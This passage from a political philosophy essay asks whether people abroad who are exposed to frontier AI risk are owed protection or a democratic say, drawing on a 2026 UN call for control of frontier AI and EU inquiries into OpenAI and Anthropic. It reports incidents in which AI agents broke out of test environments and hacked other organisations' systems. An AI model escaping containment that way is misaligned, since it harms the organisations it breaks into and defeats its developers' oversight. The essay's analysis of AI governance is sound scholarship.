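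So the mission doesn't create subjection. If it did, OpenAI could set her free by deleting a sentence from its website.

She may even be slightly worse off with the rival. It has no safety committee with a duty to ignore shareholders, and no attorney general has the job of representing humanity against it. The difference could be small, since California is suing OpenAI under laws it could use against any business.

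The rival has a duty to answer even if it promises nothing. If you let out your neighbour's house while she is abroad, without telling her, and keep the rent, you owe her at least as full an account as the person who mended her roof to help her, because you made a decision that was hers. By the same reasoning, a company that gambles with her life for money owes her at least as much of an explanation as one that does it for her own good.

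The mission might still be evidence of a power that OpenAI already had. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". This shows what the founders believed, which matters if, as Pettit thinks, an agent can dominate people only with a power it knows about. It doesn't show that OpenAI had such a power, since a small start-up can promise to benefit humanity without having any power over it, and a secretive company with a huge data centre may have a great deal. A company's models are therefore better evidence of whether it can endanger the woman than its mission statement is.

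OpenAI's mission does take away one excuse. The rival can tell her that strangers in Kenya are none of its business, which is consistent, though a bad answer if the rival is endangering her. OpenAI can't consistently say this, because it has accepted donations and a tax exemption in the name of benefiting all of humanity, which includes her.

The law has a similar rule, estoppel, which can stop people from going back on what they have led others to rely on. It probably wouldn't help her in court, since she never relied on anything OpenAI said. OpenAI's donors have a better claim to have relied on what it said, but the one who sued did so too late. Her argument is a moral one about consistency, and it is stronger because Altman said in 2016 that he would object in her position. He may have changed his mind about holding elections, but he would have to explain why an objection he thought reasonable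 for himself is unreasonable when she makes it.

OpenAI also has more to explain to the woman in Nairobi than the rival does. Both have to justify the danger, but OpenAI has promised her a benefit as well, so she can reasonably ask what she is getting. Under the agreement with California, the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. She will be able to read it, but OpenAI has agreed to make senior staff available for questions every quarter only to the attorney general of California.

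## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI, and whether outsiders are owed protection or a say

The woman in Nairobi can't question OpenAI's staff, but she can vote in Kenyan elections. In September 2026 Kenya's president, William Ruto, joined other leaders in calling for control over the most capable AI models. Most of their demands would make her safer. Only one, made tentatively, would give her country a share in decisions. Some philosophers would see nothing wrong with this emphasis on safety, because they think foreigners who endanger her owe her protection and not a vote.

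### What the leaders asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. The copy that the Finnish president's office published that day lists 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa but not the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

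The call followed several incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said the week before the call that the state would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products. Two days after the launch, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

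The leaders' demands would do different things for an exposed outsider:

| Demand | Who would have to act | What an exposed outsider would get |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Companies | Protection |
| Common standards and shared reports of serious incidents | Governments and regional organisations | Protection, and information her government could use |
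| Access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Governments and regional organisations | A government that can judge the danger for itself |
| An international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | UN member states | Possibly a say, through her government |

The leaders addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a government can compel an unwilling company to test. They asked UN members only to "explore" the institution.

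Suppose a company's new model crosses a threshold for designing pathogens, and the institution convenes every government in Geneva. The model already exists by then, and although Kenya's delegate can speak, she can't make the company do anything unless states have already agreed on what the meeting may decide. A vote on the standards would help Kenya more, because standards could apply before a company starts training. But the leaders didn't say who would vote on the standards, or whether a country that voted against them would have to comply.

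They also wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". A model that always did exactly what a company's founders wanted would meet this condition. Such a model would remove the danger of a system escaping its developers, but the founders still wouldn't be accountable to the woman in Nairobi.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year and with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in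 decisions about it. This is close to the all-affected principle, applied to countries instead of people. Guterres based the claim on exposure, so he didn't need to show that anyone was ruling those countries.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to "the rules that affect them". She agreed that an AI developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". That power would help if a chatbot started giving dangerous advice in a Barbadian hospital, but not if somebody in another country designed a virus using a model that Barbados never bought.

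None of this is binding yet. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission signed the call, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests sent to leading developers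 covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. The Commission could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

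The companies may have a good defence. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The agents broke out during tests, so some lawyers think the incidents fall outside it. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. This matters because OpenAI found that a model it used only for internal research had played the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

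An exemption for research makes sense while the research stays in the laboratory, since researchers couldn't get much done if every experiment needed the paperwork of a product launch. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting outside the laboratory, although nobody meant to test it there. If the exemption still covers it, European law regulates the AI that companies sell but not the risk of an accident while they develop it. The leaders' call has a similar weakness, because testing a model before release doesn't protect anyone from what it does during the tests.

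The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations in the EU. That is a natural question under a law about risks to Europe, but it concerns the safety of Europeans, not Kenyans. If the Commission made OpenAI build more secure test environments, the woman in Nairobi would benefit as much as anyone in Brussels. She would be protected without having any say, which is roughly the arrangement recommended in the next argument.

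### A neighbour with a dangerous factory

If a man makes fireworks in a building next to your house, you can demand that he store the gunpowder properly, warn you about accidents and pay for any damage. If he can't make the place reasonably safe, you can demand that he close it. But you aren't entitled to a seat on his board or a say in whether he makes rockets or sparklers, and it would be strange to say that he governs you. By the same reasoning, the woman in Nairobi has a claim to safe training runs, but the companies and their governments can satisfy it without giving her a vote.

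Ben Saunders gives a general version of this view in *Immigration, Rights and Democracy* (2011), a reply to Abizadeh's argument about borders. He denies that a state always owes a democratic say to the people it coerces, since respecting their rights may be enough. If this is true of people whom border guards turn back by force, it should be at least as true of people whom nobody coerces.

Rights may also protect the woman better than a vote would. In a worldwide referendum on a training run, she would have one vote among several billion, and most people might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe in return for cheaper medicine. A right not to be exposed to such a risk would protect her even if everyone else voted to take it, which is a good reason to want rights first.

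Other philosophers worry that giving outsiders a vote could weaken democracy. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), Miller argues that a demos works well when its members trust and identify with one another and expect to keep making decisions together. A citizen who loses a vote can accept the result partly because she expects a hearing next time. People from every country who voted together on a single training run would have little reason to expect that.

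The political theorist Sarah Song reaches a similar conclusion in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012). She argues that people can decide together democratically only if they are political equals, which requires some institution to secure rights such as free speech. She thinks states are best placed to do this. People also feel most solidarity within states, and states give voters representatives they can identify and hold to account. A demos that changed with every decision, depending on whom the decision affected or coerced, would make all this much harder. Song also rejects a single worldwide demos under a world state.

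These arguments are strong against a worldwide referendum but much weaker against the institution the leaders proposed, in which governments would presumably take part and people would keep voting in their own countries. Song's point about representatives even counts in the institution's favour, because Kenyans know who speaks for them and can vote him out if he bargains badly. Emiratis can't do the same to the deputy prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, who also signed the call. But people in that position need a say in their own country first, and keeping their country out of the institution wouldn't give them one.

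The comparison with the factory also leaves out why the neighbour is safe. She has no seat on the board, but a law governs how gunpowder is stored, an inspector enforces it, and she votes for the people who can change it. Støre's remark about arms companies assumes the same arrangement, since Norwegians control the state that would step in. If the factory is just across a border, its neighbour may still be entitled to notice and a chance to object, as people exposed to pollution from abroad are under some human rights rulings. But she has no vote on the safety law, just as the woman in Nairobi has no vote on California's.

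### Protection that someone else can withdraw

Republicans would object that even a careful manufacturer still has power over his neighbours, and the same objection applies to the voluntary commitment that the heads of AI companies signed at the White House. Guterres made a related point before the call, warning that isolated pauses nobody can verify won't solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for independent verification instead of self-reporting by companies (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

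Saunders could agree with all of this. If the woman has a right to protection, a company's promise to be careful isn't enough, and she can demand a law. So this reply is a good objection to voluntary protection, but it doesn't show that she needs a say.

The argument is stronger when we ask who controls the law, since American legislators could repeal it without asking the woman in Kenya whom it protects. A treaty that nobody could weaken without the agreement of the exposed countries would protect her more securely. But it would also give Kenya a say, because Kenya could veto any change.

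The woman in Nairobi is already at home, so she can't escape worsening laws abroad by going home, as a Kenyan tourist in Norway could. This difference answers an objection someone might raise, that this is too much security to ask for because the tourist also relies on laws that Norwegians could repeal tomorrow.

### How much risk is acceptable

No factory is perfectly safe, and neither is any useful technology. When people say that a developer owes the woman safety, they must mean that the risk to her should be below some level, which somebody has to choose.

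Suppose officials are choosing a limit for the yearly chance that AI kills everyone on earth. A limit of one in 10,000 would mean about 800,000 expected deaths a year, and a limit of one in 20,000 about 400,000. Suppose also that AI development under either limit would lead to a cure for malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them in Africa. Somebody who only counted deaths would reject the first limit and accept the second. Somebody who thought that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive might reject both. A Kenyan mother might accept more risk than a Californian who has never worried about malaria, or she might resent the suggestion that she should risk her children's lives for a cure that could save them.

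Scientists can help estimate these numbers, but they can't tell people how to weigh a cure against extinction. So even a policy of pure protection includes a political choice. I think this is the best reply to the objection, because it applies even if the protectors are honest and competent.

Still, it doesn't follow that everyone exposed to a risk should help choose its level. Officials in one country decide how strong its dams should be. People downstream in another country can reasonably insist on a safe dam without insisting on a vote. If we say they should have a vote because the decision matters so much to them, we are relying on the all-affected principle again.

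A narrower argument avoids this. Developers and their governments collect most of the profits from AI, so they are judging their own case when they decide how much risk other people must accept. If two neighbours disagree about how much noise is too much, the one who makes the noise shouldn't decide. They could ask an arbitrator, but she would hardly be impartial if only the noisy neighbour had chosen her. The quiet neighbour needs a say in choosing her, but not in how the other one lives. Similarly, Kenya might claim a say in choosing the people who set the limit on risk without claiming a say in what Anthropic builds below it.

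Setting a limit could also subject the woman to a new authority. Before the limit exists, she can object that a training run endangers her without good reason. Once an international body with the power to settle such disputes has declared a certain level of risk acceptable, a court may reject her complaint about any run that stays below it. The body has then taken a claim away from her, much as a law giving developers immunity from lawsuits would. Someone who thinks that only law subjects people could therefore accept that the body set up to protect her subjects her, while denying that the training run does. On that view, protecting her through a worldwide standard gives her a claim to a say in that standard.

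### Rights that their holders can use

Some rights give people a good deal of control. Suppose only a government inspector can act against the fireworks factory. You are protected if the inspector does her job, but she decides whether to act. If instead you can get a court order yourself, you can stop the owner, let him carry on, or let him carry on only if he pays for a thicker wall. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described someone with such control over another person's duty as a small-scale sovereign.

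So an outsider with a strong enough right already has a kind of say. This reply is compatible with the demand for protection. If it is right, someone who demands effective rights for the woman in Nairobi is asking for some of what the defenders of a say want. Republican theorists should welcome this, since they count the ability to contest a decision as part of controlling it.

But a court order gives her less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, she can use it to make a developer obey the standard but not to change the standard. If the permitted risk is one in 10,000 and the developer's risk is one in 11,000, she loses. Second, the factory owner can bargain with a few neighbours, while a developer would have to bargain with eight billion people. If each of them could stop a training run, someone always would, as Häggström found when he considered asking everyone for consent. If a judge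 could refuse the order whenever the benefits seemed large enough, the judge would control the risk instead.

Governments could hold the right on their people's behalf. Whenever a developer failed an independent evaluation, a government could ask a court for a temporary halt, as Australia did over the French tests. There would be fewer than two hundred possible claimants, so the developer could at least negotiate with them. The woman's control would be much more remote, because she would have to persuade her own government to act, but she controls the rest of Kenyan foreign policy in the same way.

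The call would help Kenya use such a right, since a government can't challenge an evaluation it can't understand. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Giving those countries their own evaluators could do more for their influence than a seat at a meeting where only the Americans and the Chinese know what the models can do.

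### A person whose own state protects her completely

Suppose Kenya can shield its people from anything a foreign AI system might do. Its laboratories can stop any pathogen at the border, no foreign software can get into its networks, and the shield costs nothing and inconveniences no one. A company in California then begins a reckless training run. The woman might pity the Californians, but it is hard to see what complaint she would have of her own, since the company can't endanger her and the shield is controlled by a government she can vote out.

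Even if the company were careful, her safety would still depend on it. With the shield, she has no complaint about danger or about lacking a say, because the company has no power over her.

A woman in Sacramento with a similar shield against AI would still have a claim to vote in California, because the state taxes her, regulates her work and decides what happens if she breaks the law. The Nairobi woman's claim against California depends entirely on the danger, so protection at home can end it. This supports the view that the Nairobi woman is owed protection first, and it suggests that any say she is owed is a means of controlling a particular risk rather than a share in governing California.

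A defender of the all-subjected principle could reply that ending someone's subjection always ends her claim to a say. A colony that becomes independent no longer has a claim to seats in the imperial parliament, but nobody concludes that it was only ever owed protection. This reply is fair, because the shield shows only that her claim would lapse without the danger. The danger could still be a form of subjection while it lasts.

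The result also changes if the shield is expensive. Suppose Kenya has to spend a tenth of its budget on it and closes schools to find the money. The woman is safe, but only because her country has rearranged its affairs around a foreign company's decisions. She could demand that the company or the United States pay. Even if they did, Kenyans would have to keep watching the company and rebuild the shield whenever it trained a more powerful model. They would be a little like the governments that watched the moods of the man with the doomsday device, though the company wouldn't be asking them for anything.

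No country has a shield against catastrophic AI risk from abroad. Guterres says that any government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, including from AI, but he adds that the risks don't stop at borders. Kenya could make its hospitals harder to hack and prepare for epidemics, both worth doing anyway. But most of the protection against a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, has to come from rules about what happens in the data centre. The people who write and enforce those rules are mostly in the United States and China, and Ruto's signature on the call doesn't oblige them to consult him.
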